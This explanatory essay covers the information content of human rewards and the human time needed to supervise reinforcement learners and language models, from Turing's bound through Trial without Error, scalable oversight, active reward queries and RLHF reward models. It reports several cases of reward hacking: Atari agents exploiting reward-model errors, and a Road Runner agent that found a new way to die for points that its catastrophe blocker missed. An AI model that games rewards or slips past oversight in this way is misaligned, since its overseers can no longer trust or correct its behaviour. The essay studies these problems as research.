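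Turing's remedy was to give the teacher "unemotional" channels. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, and would then send the orders separately. He expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards needed. Suppose the household robot can already tell the 20 kinds of object and the 8 places apart but does not know their names. Matching 28 words to 28 meanings takes up to 98 bits, which is more than the 60 needed to teach the whole task by reward. But once the robot knows the words, a sentence like "cups go in the sink" conveys 3 bits without any reward, and 20 such sentences complete the task. The words still work when the owner rearranges her kitchen or wants the robot to fetch things instead of putting them away. Teaching language may not be worthwhile for a robot with a single job, but with a general-purpose agent it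 very quickly saves more rewards than it requires.

This remedy still counts as training by human reward alone if the robot learns the language from rewards, much as Mikolov and colleagues proposed in their roadmap.

### Where the limit applies

Turing's bound assumes that rewards have only two values, but a rater can also give grades. The slider that people used to train the virtual dog had 101 whole-number positions, so a single rating could in principle carry log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. It would carry that much only if the person used all the positions equally often and meant something different by +31 and +32. Even a well-designed score for partial success would probably give an agent only a few useful bits.

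The timing of a reward carries information too. If the owner watches the robot for 1,000 steps and presses green once, her choice of moment carries about 10 bits. This exceeds Turing's limit of one bit per reward because the 999 silences also carry information. A stricter version of the bound would count every moment at which the teacher could have given a reward. Many algorithms discard part of this information; TAMER, for example, ignores the silences.

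The most important exception is that an agent learns from more than its rewards. A robot that roams the house for a week without anyone pressing the reward button can still learn where the doors are and that cups break when it drops them. Knox and Stone gave their maze robots a complete map, and some of them used it to find a detour that no reward had indicated.

The bound therefore limits how much the teacher can convey about the goal, but not how much the agent can learn about the world. If the robot understands its surroundings well and considers 1,000 outcomes equally likely to be the one its owner wants, 10 bits are enough to identify the right one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a few rewards can set an agent's goal. But the robot still has to distinguish the outcome its owner had in mind from everything else that was true when she pressed the button.

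### The argument over language models

In 2025, developers' growing use of reinforcement learning on language models revived interest in Turing's calculation. Most of the rewards in this training come from automatic checks, but the calculation is the same when a person approves or rejects a finished answer.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms, learn roughly one bit per episode when the only reward comes at the end. COACH is also a policy-gradient method. Each update in these methods is a direction of change multiplied by an advantage. The agent can calculate the direction from its own policy, so only the advantage carries information about what the teacher wants. If the advantage can take B different values, one update carries at most log₂ B bits of that information, regardless of episode length or network size. If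 the agent never receives a reward, the advantage is always the same and the agent learns nothing. Thinking Machines adds that this limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an agent that also learns to predict its observations could learn more from each episode.

If rewards contain so little information, a model should need only a small number of adjustable parameters to store what it learns from them. The company tested this by having a model attempt about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. The researchers left the original network of 8 billion parameters unchanged and trained an add-on with 3 million. The add-on learned as well as a network whose parameters were all trained. This result fits the estimate but is a weak test of it, because networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. The add-on therefore had room for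 about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the estimated maximum.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* compares supervised and reinforcement learning in a set of small experiments. A learner that was told the right answer needed 2 episodes. With yes/no rewards, the number of episodes grew almost in proportion to the number of options n, as n^0.89. The write-up presents this as support for one bit per episode, but at that rate 7 episodes would be enough to find one option among 100. The growth is closer to what H(p) predicts for a learner that mostly guesses wrong.

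In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord concludes that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pre-training. Early in pre-training, a model can learn up to 16 bits from each token of text. This falls to about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. A reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single yes/no reward gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that would take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an episode has about a million tokens, which means less than a millionth of a bit per token. The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer, and an agent that manages month-long projects would receive at most one bit a month.

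Karpathy described the same problem to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model tries a mathematics problem 100 times and gets the right answer three times, training makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns before the solution. A person would review the work and decide which parts were good. Karpathy still considers reinforcement learning better than the pure imitation that came before it.

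In Patel's own comparison, the gap in bits between seeing the right answer and getting a reward depends on how often the agent already succeeds. Consider a model that has to guess the word after "put the cups in the" from 100,000 equally likely candidates. If it is shown the right word, it learns 16.6 bits. If it guesses and is told only whether it was right, it learns an average of 0.00018 bits, about 90,000 times less. At a success rate of one half, the reward carries one bit. Reward is therefore almost useless for teaching a model to write, but quite effective for improving one that already writes well.

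The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts this last point but disputes the conclusions people have drawn from it. Its author used to agree with Ord, and was puzzled that reinforcement learning often improves a language model within ten updates. The essay argues that the few bits in a reward are all about the task, while most of what a model learns in pre-training is unrelated to it. Ord had raised this possibility himself, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. He also stressed that his figures are upper limits and don't show how much a model actually learns.

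The fast improvement is consistent with the counting argument. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per update, so ten updates can carry up to 5,120 bits, which is plenty for a small correction to a capable model.

The essay's other evidence is that a model improves less by imitating its own successful answers than by learning directly from the reward, even though imitation gives it a correction on every token. Counting bits per token would suggest the opposite. But the model wrote those answers itself, so the only information they add about the task is which attempts succeeded, and the reward already provided that. The comparison shows that one algorithm can make better use of the same bit than another, but not that the bit contains more than Turing thought. The essay calls itself speculative and assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want, which is a generous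 assumption when the reward comes from a human rater.

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that developers need 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to get the same gain as from 100 times more computing when the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The answer matters for company budgets but has little bearing on how much a teacher can convey with each reward.

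Ord and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* largely agree about breadth, the part of the debate most relevant to a general-purpose agent. Ord recalls that training a DeepMind agent by reward on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another, and that a DeepMind agent with superhuman skill at Go could not play noughts and crosses against a child. Pre-training gave language models their breadth because the text covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen. According to the essay, reward improves the rewarded task and leaves the others about the same or slightly worse. If so, a person who trains a general agent by reward alone has to reward it in every area where it should be competent, at least until it understands instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed 5.3 million episodes even though pre-training had already taught it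 to write, and if the reward had come from humans, a person would have had to judge every episode.

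## What supervision costs in human time

If a person had judged DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes at one minute each, the work would have taken about 88,000 hours, or 44 years at 2,000 hours a year. Three numbers are enough for an estimate of this kind:

cost = number of judgements × time per judgement × price of the rater's time

Suppose an agent practises for 10 million steps and a person watches all of them at 15 steps a second. That takes about 185 hours and costs about $3,700 at $20 an hour. If she watches only 1% of the steps, the agent gets the same amount of practice, but she works less than two hours and earns $37. The lower figure assumes that she judges as fast as the agent acts. If she watches the 1% as about 6,700 one-second clips and thinks for three seconds after each, she needs more than seven hours.

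The number of judgements depends mostly on the learning algorithm and on how many different tasks the agent has to learn. The time per judgement depends on how long the behaviour takes to watch and understand. The price depends on what the rater has to know and on whether she has to stand by between judgements. An owner who trains her own robot works unpaid, but the training still takes up her free time.

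Programmed rewards take human time too. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, recalls that Sony's researchers spent a lot of time working out what to change before their racing agent beat champion Gran Turismo players, and that OpenAI had experts on the game Dota 2 design the reward for its agent. However, people do this work only once, and each judgement then takes almost no human time. If a formula takes 40 hours to write and a human judgement takes one minute, human reward saves time only if the agent needs fewer than 2,400 judgements. Human reward therefore suits an agent that has to learn many tasks from a few judgements each, but it takes a great deal of time if every task needs millions.

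### Four hours of Pong

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues measured how long a person has to watch an agent to keep it from ever causing a catastrophe. Their agents learned three Atari games from the game score, so this was not training with human reward alone. But a person watched every frame and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty for trying it.

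Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose some outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers watched the agent for about four and a half hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could react. A program then learned to imitate their decisions and blocked the agent's catastrophic actions for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

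Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues break the human time down as follows:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the imitating program needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.4 hours of human time.

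The second factor can become very large. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes from an agent this careful would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching, or nearly a year of eight-hour days. By the formula for H(p), each observation of the careful agent carries about 1/300 as much information as one of the beginner. A more competent agent can therefore take more human time to supervise, even on a task this simple.

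The researchers also considered a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe would be walking off a ledge. An agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has ledges, and they estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch it. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, it would take two and a half years without a break. Both figures are extrapolations from one method, and the researchers suggest ways to reduce the time, such as having the agent look for catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them.

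Supervision may also have to continue after the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes. In another set of runs, agents received large penalties for catastrophes but nobody blocked their actions, and they never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. A general-purpose agent has to keep learning new tasks, so this solution would not work for it. Today's much larger networks may or may not forget in the same way, but an owner who trains her robot to do the laundry would want to check that it still handles cups correctly.

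The accuracy of the judgements matters as well as their number. In Road Runner, the agent could score more points by getting itself killed and repeating the first level. An early version of the blocking program failed when the agent found a new place on the screen to do this. The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames they had labelled, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the program. The death rate fell to a twentieth of its earlier level.

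### Oversight as a limited budget

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls the general problem "scalable oversight". Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designer wants to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. If each inspection takes three hours, inspecting 1,000 practice runs takes a year and a half of full-time work. The designer therefore has to use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible.

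Signals that take little human time to collect don't reveal some mistakes. An office-cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and a clean floor looks the same whether or not the robot threw away a phone. Asking everyone in the office if they have lost anything would uncover the mistake, but the robot can't do that after every cleaning.

Amodei and colleagues treat this as a problem of using limited supervision well. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, as they call it, the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes or time steps, but its performance in all of them counts. It can use the unrewarded ones to learn how the office works, and would learn very slowly if it ignored them. It can also learn which quick checks predict the result of a slower evaluation, an idea that reward models take further. For example, it might find that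 the answer to "is the room clean?" agrees well with a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer.

They also suggest dividing the work among agents at different levels. A top-level agent chooses a few broad tasks, such as cleaning the kitchen, and rewards lower-level agents for carrying them out. The person judges only the top-level agent, so one judgement covers hours of activity. They warn that the lower-level agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent might not serve the person's.

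The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since broadened. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem to the expense of frequent human evaluation and to some behaviour being too complex for people to evaluate easily. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the supervision of models that know or can do more than their supervisor. A large enough budget would let the designer of the cleaning robot inspect every run, but extra hours are much less useful to a rater who can't recognise a good result.

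### Judging harder work

Under this formula, difficult work becomes expensive to judge long before agents surpass their raters. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 judgements to learn to put cups in the sink, and the same number to learn to prepare tax returns. Anyone can judge a cup in about a second, so at $20 an hour the judgements cost less than $6 in total. An accountant might need an hour to check a tax return and charge $100 for it, which brings the total to $100,000. Each judgement takes 3,600 times as long and each hour costs 5 times as much, so the total is 18,000 times higher. This optimistically assumes that the harder task needs no more judgements.

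Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that were easy to judge. The person only had to see that one was about to happen, which took no skill at the game. An ordinary lost point in Pong is harder to judge because the decisive mistake often happens hundreds of frames earlier. A rater would have to understand the game well enough to find that mistake and punish it.

Checking work can be much faster than doing it. A person can check a completed Sudoku in a minute even if solving it would take her an hour, and for tasks like this the time needed to check rises slowly with difficulty. *AI Alignment* lists tasks that are hard to check, including summaries of books and complex computer code. A rater has to read the book to know whether a summary leaves out something important. If that takes eight hours, judging summaries of 1,000 different books takes four years of full-time work.

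Reward also wastes an expert's time. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends an eight-hour day reviewing a program and can then only press a green or red button, the agent gets at most one bit of information for $800.

### Paying to see the reward

The rater doesn't need to give a reward that the agent can already predict. In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides when to ask for one. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (first presented at a 2016 workshop), have the agent choose at each step which action to take and whether to look at the resulting reward. The agent tries to maximise its total reward minus a fixed amount c for each look. Rewards count even if the agent doesn't look at them, so it can't avoid a low reward by not looking.

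*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments, where each patient's evaluation by doctors costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but standard methods don't factor in this cost when determining whether to continue.

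The ideal agent looks at a reward if the expected gain from what it would learn is greater than the price. Suppose the household robot is 70% sure that towels belong in the bathroom and otherwise expects them to belong in the bedroom. A correctly placed towel is worth 1 and a misplaced one 0. It puts the first towel in the bathroom and has ten more to put away. Without a look at the reward, it will put them all in the bathroom too. A look would reveal a mistake with a probability of 0.3, and the robot would then place the other ten correctly:

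expected gain = 0.3 × 1 × 10 = 3

If the penalty for a look is 2, the robot should ask, unless only five more towels remain, because the expected gain is then 1.5. The designer has to set the penalty in the same units as the reward, which means deciding how many misplaced towels are as bad as one interruption.

Under this rule, an agent facing a simple repeated choice, such as where to put the next towel, should ask at the beginning and then stop for good. If an answer isn't worth the owner's time now, it won't be worth it later, when the agent knows no more and has less time left to use the answer. The agent also shouldn't ask about anything it can't avoid. If the robot has to cross the hall to get anywhere, knowing how the owner feels about that can't change what it does. Since the robot can observe the world without taking the owner's time, it may do better to explore the house before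 asking any questions.

Standard learning algorithms handle this badly. As Schulze and Evans explain, taking an action and looking at the reward always yields c less than taking the same action without looking. A learner that only compares the rewards of its actions therefore learns never to look, and so learns nothing else about its task. Calculating the gain from a single look doesn't solve the problem either. If rewards are noisy, the robot might need three bad results in a row before it switches to a different action. The first look then has no value on its own, so the robot never gets to the third. Planning exactly over every possible series of looks is infeasible even in small problems. With six options and 10,000 rounds, there are on the order of 10⁴⁸ situations to consider.

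Krueger and colleagues therefore use an approximation. The agent estimates how many looks it would take for its second-best option to overtake its best one, and multiplies this number by the penalty for each look. It keeps looking as long as the result is smaller than the loss it expects from committing to its current best option, scaled by an adjustable factor. In their tests with penalties of 2 and 50 per look, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better when the penalty changed. In another test with a high penalty, an agent that never looked did remarkably well. They describe the experiments as limited.

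Schulze and Evans had their agent simulate up to 200,000 possible futures before each decision. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, it averaged 60.2, compared with 55.7 for an agent that followed a simple rule of looking at the reward the first N times it tried each action. In a problem with ten states and 50 episodes, however, the simple rule scored 42.9 and the simulating agent 32.9, because the same number of simulations covered far less of what could happen. The test problems also suited the simple rule, since no reward was much noisier than the others. Still, a household robot faces vastly more than ten states, so the simple rule is currently more practical, even though simulation is the mathematically better method.

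More recent work applies the rule to assistants that ask questions in words. In *Value of Information* (2026), a language model compares several possible questions. For each one, it generates plausible replies and calculates how much better its best action would be, on average, if it knew the reply. It asks the best question only if this improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also accounts for the possibility that the user may correct a wrong action, so acting can be another way to get information.

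### How much selective asking saves

Satici and Roberts (2025), in *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, tested selective requests for reward on somewhat larger tasks. Their agent measures how clearly it prefers one action and how confident it is in its reward prediction. If its combined confidence is low, it requests the real reward. Otherwise, it learns from the predicted one. The version they recommend also lowers the agent's confidence with every step since the last real reward, so it can't go long without one.

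Programs gave the rewards. The last two columns of this table show how long a person would have needed to give them, at the 0.8 seconds per reward measured in Pong.

| Task | Rewards, standard method | Rewards, selective asking | Human time, standard | Human time, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a key and a lock in a grid | 226,000 | 123,000 | 50 hours | 27 hours |
| Pushing a block with a robot arm | 961,000 | 216,000 | 214 hours | 48 hours |
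| Parking a car | 431,000 | 101,000 | 96 hours | 22 hours |

Final performance was about the same with both methods. Even the reduced figures are high for one person and one narrow task. The agent's confidence alone was not a reliable way to decide when to ask for a reward. Without the rule that lowers that confidence over time, the parking agent asked for only 27,000 rewards but parked much worse, scoring −9.15 instead of about −5.5.

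Some of the savings come from asking for rewards less often, regardless of when the agent asks. With Satici and Roberts's settings, even a completely confident agent asks at every fourth step. In the key-and-lock task, an agent that skipped rewards on a fixed schedule, without measuring its confidence, needed 180,000 rewards. That was fewer than the standard method needed, though the agent scored somewhat lower.

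Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, found the same thing more clearly. A simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube could ask a simulated expert for help. It succeeded 61% of the time if it never asked and 100% if it always asked. Asking only when progress stalled also gave 100%, with about half as much help, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute the match between these two strategies to the simplicity of the task, where help is about equally useful at any moment.

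All these counts leave out the time a person spends waiting. Krueger and colleagues assume that the rater answers immediately, and acknowledge that being on call is itself a burden. If the agent in the first example practises for 185 hours and could need an answer at any moment, the rater may have to stay nearby for all 185 hours, even if her answers take less than two. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), people who supervise learning robots still generally have to monitor them and decide when to step in. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the agent could hold back an unfamiliar action and send it to a person to judge later. This works only if the robot can wait safely, so it would not help when the robot is halfway down the stairs with the cup.

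Language models avoid most of this problem because their answers can wait until a rater has time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model trained on fewer than 20,000 comparisons between answers matched one trained on 200,000 by a standard method. At one minute per comparison, this would reduce the human time from about 3,300 hours to about 330. The system estimates how uncertain its reward model is to choose which answers to compare. It also updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons instead of collecting all the data first, so choosing which answers to compare explains only part of the gain. The researchers expect one million comparisons to eventually be as effective as a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

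Researchers disagree about which pairs of answers raters should compare. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or exceeded the results of standard data collection with as little as a sixth of the data. Two of their methods favour pairs predicted to differ greatly in quality, because these give a clear signal for fine-tuning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead selects pairs that are almost equally good. The outcome of a near-tie is the hardest to predict, so by Turing's kind of calculation it gives the most information about the rater's preferences. The two approaches have partly different aims, since the first seeks good training examples for the language model and the second seeks an accurate reward model.

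The time a rater spends on each question could change which method is better, but these experiments can't show by how much. Asghari and colleagues simulated the human choices with another reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), which also reports savings, used a stand-in for the rater and leaves tests with people to future work. A program compares two nearly identical essays as quickly as it compares a good one with a terrible one, but a person might spend ten minutes on the first pair and a few seconds on the second. A method that halves the number of questions by asking only the hardest ones could therefore easily take more of the rater's time.

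## Replacing the rater with a learned or automatic one

An agent that asks for fewer rewards still has to learn from the actions nobody rates. A reward model can supply the missing rewards by predicting the rater's judgement. TAMER also predicts the trainer's reward, but its agent considers only the predicted reward for its next action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to maximise predicted reward over time, while people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

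### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters in this method don't give rewards directly. They watch two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and choose the one they prefer. They can also call the clips equally good or say that they can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to every step the agent takes. The numbers for all the steps in clip A add up to its score, r(A), and the two scores determine the predicted choice:

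P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings work in a similar way. The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if A is ahead by 1, and 0.95 if A is ahead by 3.

Suppose the household robot's owner compares clip A, in which the robot carries a cup towards the kitchen, with clip B, in which it carries a cup around the sofa. The reward model, still poorly trained, gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.0, so the predicted probability that she chooses A is 1/(1 + e^0.8) = 0.31. She chooses A. With a step size of 1, training raises A's score by 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, to 0.89, and lowers B's by the same amount, to 0.31. The predicted probability is now 0.64. If it had started at 0.95, each score would have moved by only 0.05. In a real network, one judgement also changes the scores of similar clips, because all the scores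 depend on the same weights.

A rater's mistake about an obvious pair would change the scores a lot, so Christiano and colleagues assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. Suppose A is ahead by 10 points and the rater picks B by accident. Both scores would move by almost 1 without the assumption, but they move by less than 0.001 with it, because a mistake is by far the most likely explanation for that answer.

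Comparisons avoid the problem of generous trainers, because a rater can't prefer both clips. However, they don't fix the zero point of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward for every step would raise both clips' scores equally and leave every prediction unchanged, but in a task that ends, such a constant can decide whether the agent finishes or circles forever. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero, and they hid all endings from the agent. They hid the endings for a different reason, explained in the longer version of their paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). If an episode stops whenever a simulated robot falls over, the ending itself reveals something about the task. With the endings hidden, the rater's judgements were the agent's only guidance about what to do, so this is a fairly pure case of training by human reward.

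The agent keeps practising and adjusting its policy to get more predicted reward. Meanwhile, a program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to the rater, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. The rater has to keep judging new clips because the agent changes, and a reward model trained on clips of an unskilled agent may be wrong about a skilled one. When the researchers collected all the judgements from a simulated rater at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

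The program showed the rater the pairs on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most. This is a rough way to choose which pairs to ask about, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

### What a few hours of judgements achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a programmed reward, which the researchers withheld from the agents and used to measure results and simulate additional raters. Most of the human raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task.

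In the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 judgements nearly matched those trained on the programmed reward. Human judgements ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those of a simulated rater that always chose the clip with more programmed reward. In one task with a four-legged robot, however, people did better than the simulated rater, apparently because they had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

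The Atari agents received 5,500 human judgements per game, with mixed results. In Q*bert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro they did better than a comparable agent trained on the game's own score. Enduro rewards a player for passing other cars, which a beginner rarely manages by chance. The raters also favoured any progress towards passing one. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be luck.

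Raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to make a judgement, and each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 judgements cost about $36, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* concludes from these figures that further savings in human time would bring diminishing returns. Shorter clips would not have saved much time, because raters needed a moment to understand the situation however short the clip was.

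The method is most useful when nobody has a formula for the reward. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. This took less than an hour of their time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, but found the resulting backflip much less elegant.

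All of these tasks suit the method because a rater can see in two seconds whether a robot is running or a car is overtaking. A rater could learn almost nothing from watching two seconds of work on a tax return. Each task also needed its own reward model and its own agent.

### Adding demonstrations

A rater can only compare what the agent actually does, and in some tasks an untrained agent does nothing worth comparing. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with 6,800 judgements. Both games require long exploration before anything good happens. They also noted that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, a limitation Turing had also complained about.

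They therefore started with recordings of a person playing. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings and then practised with a reward model, as before. In some experiments, a program created extra comparisons without a human rater by pairing clips from the agent's early play with clips from the recordings and marking the person's clips as better.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. In Q*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. Much of the benefit came from a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single playthrough. With about 1,000 comparisons as well as demonstrations, agents outperformed pure imitation in seven of nine games. In Pong and Enduro they became better than human players, which even perfect imitation could not have achieved.

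Most of these runs used simulated raters. Human contractors gave similar results in most games but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agents then repeated these movements without making progress, much like the robot that shuttled back and forth in front of its trainer. Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on finished reward models without further corrections, and in three games the agents learned to exploit the models' errors.

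### Requests in a simulated house

The owner of a general-purpose robot can't train a new reward model for every errand, so she needs one that judges the robot's behaviour against her request. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built such a model at DeepMind. Their agent operated in a simulated house, where a person could ask it questions or give it tasks in ordinary language, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub. It had first learned to imitate people who played the same role.

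Comparisons between clips didn't work well here because one recording might show a search for a toy and another a conversation about the colour of a chair, and it is hard to say which is better. The researchers instead had raters watch one five-minute recording at a time and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The later of two moments counts as preferred if the rater marked progress between them, and the earlier one if the rater marked a mistake. The comparison formula then applies as before.

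The reward for each step is the change in the predicted score. Suppose the score starts at 0, rises to 0.6 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, falls to 0.1 when it drops the roll, returns to 0.6 when it picks the roll up again and reaches 1.0 at the bathtub. The rewards are 0.6, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 1.0. Without discounting, the agent gains nothing by dropping the roll and picking it up again, however often it repeats this. This is exactly true only if the score depends on the current situation alone, but the network also took earlier events into account.

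The raters made 5.1 million marks in about 365,000 episodes. The recordings total more than 30,000 hours, which would take one person 15 years of full-time work to watch at normal speed. Raters could skim, so the judging may have taken less time, but people also had to play the episodes.

In live tests with new requests, the finished agent succeeded 89% of the time, more than nine-tenths of the rate people achieved in the same role. It also did significantly better than an agent that had only learned by imitation. The researchers repeated the cycle for one skill, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes, trained an agent, collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and trained again. After the second round, the agent built towers better than people did. This is good evidence that fresh judgements help, but collecting 121,000 episodes takes a great deal of human effort for one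 skill.

The result also didn't come from human reward alone, since the agent continued to imitate people throughout its training. It practised by responding to replays of recorded requests, so nobody answered if it asked a question. Abramson and colleagues add that raters tend to mark progress that is easy to see. An agent might therefore avoid a step that usually counts as a mistake, even when the request requires it.

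### Copying a live trainer

Comparisons and marks both require someone to review recordings later. In *GUIDE*, a 2024 experiment with 50 participants, Zhang, Ji and colleagues kept the live trainer but limited her work to ten minutes. She rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a rating scale, and the system matched each rating to what the agent had been doing one or two seconds earlier. A neural network learned to predict her ratings and then rated the agent in her place for another ten minutes.

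The participants had no prior knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. In two difficult maze games, one about finding a treasure and the other about catching an opponent, their agents had success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained with the same algorithm but no human feedback. The feedback made little difference in a bowling game.

However, the agents also received the game's own reward throughout, and the experiment had no version in which training continued without the copied trainer. It therefore shows that ten minutes of human feedback can help, but not how much the copy contributed. Unlike the virtual dogs' trainers, the copy also can't change its standards as the agent improves, so it might keep giving positive feedback for behavior that the real trainer would by then consider mediocre.

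### Reward models for language

Raters can also compare a language model's answers instead of clips. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human comparisons wrote summaries that raters preferred to those of a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned from examples. OpenAI then applied the method to requests of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT, whose training became the template for RLHF.

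The company started with GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. Training had three stages:

1. GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. People judged nothing at this stage.

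A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, but they aren't independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. There are 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of the 36 bits that independent comparisons could carry. Ranking is still a good use of a rater's time if she has to read the prompt only once. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model learned badly when they shuffled all the comparisons as if unrelated, and they solved this by processing the comparisons for each prompt together.

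The reward model predicted the contractors' choices correctly about 72% of the time, or about 70% for contractors whose judgements were not in its training data. This is nearly as high as the rate at which two contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

In the third stage, each answer is a complete episode with a single reward at the end. The designers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which here is the model from the first stage:

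reward = r(prompt, answer) − β × log(p_now / p_start)

Here p_now is the probability the current model gives the answer, p_start is the probability the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The program can calculate the penalty word by word. If the current model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.1, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × log 5 = 0.08. A hundred such words would add up to a penalty of 8 points.

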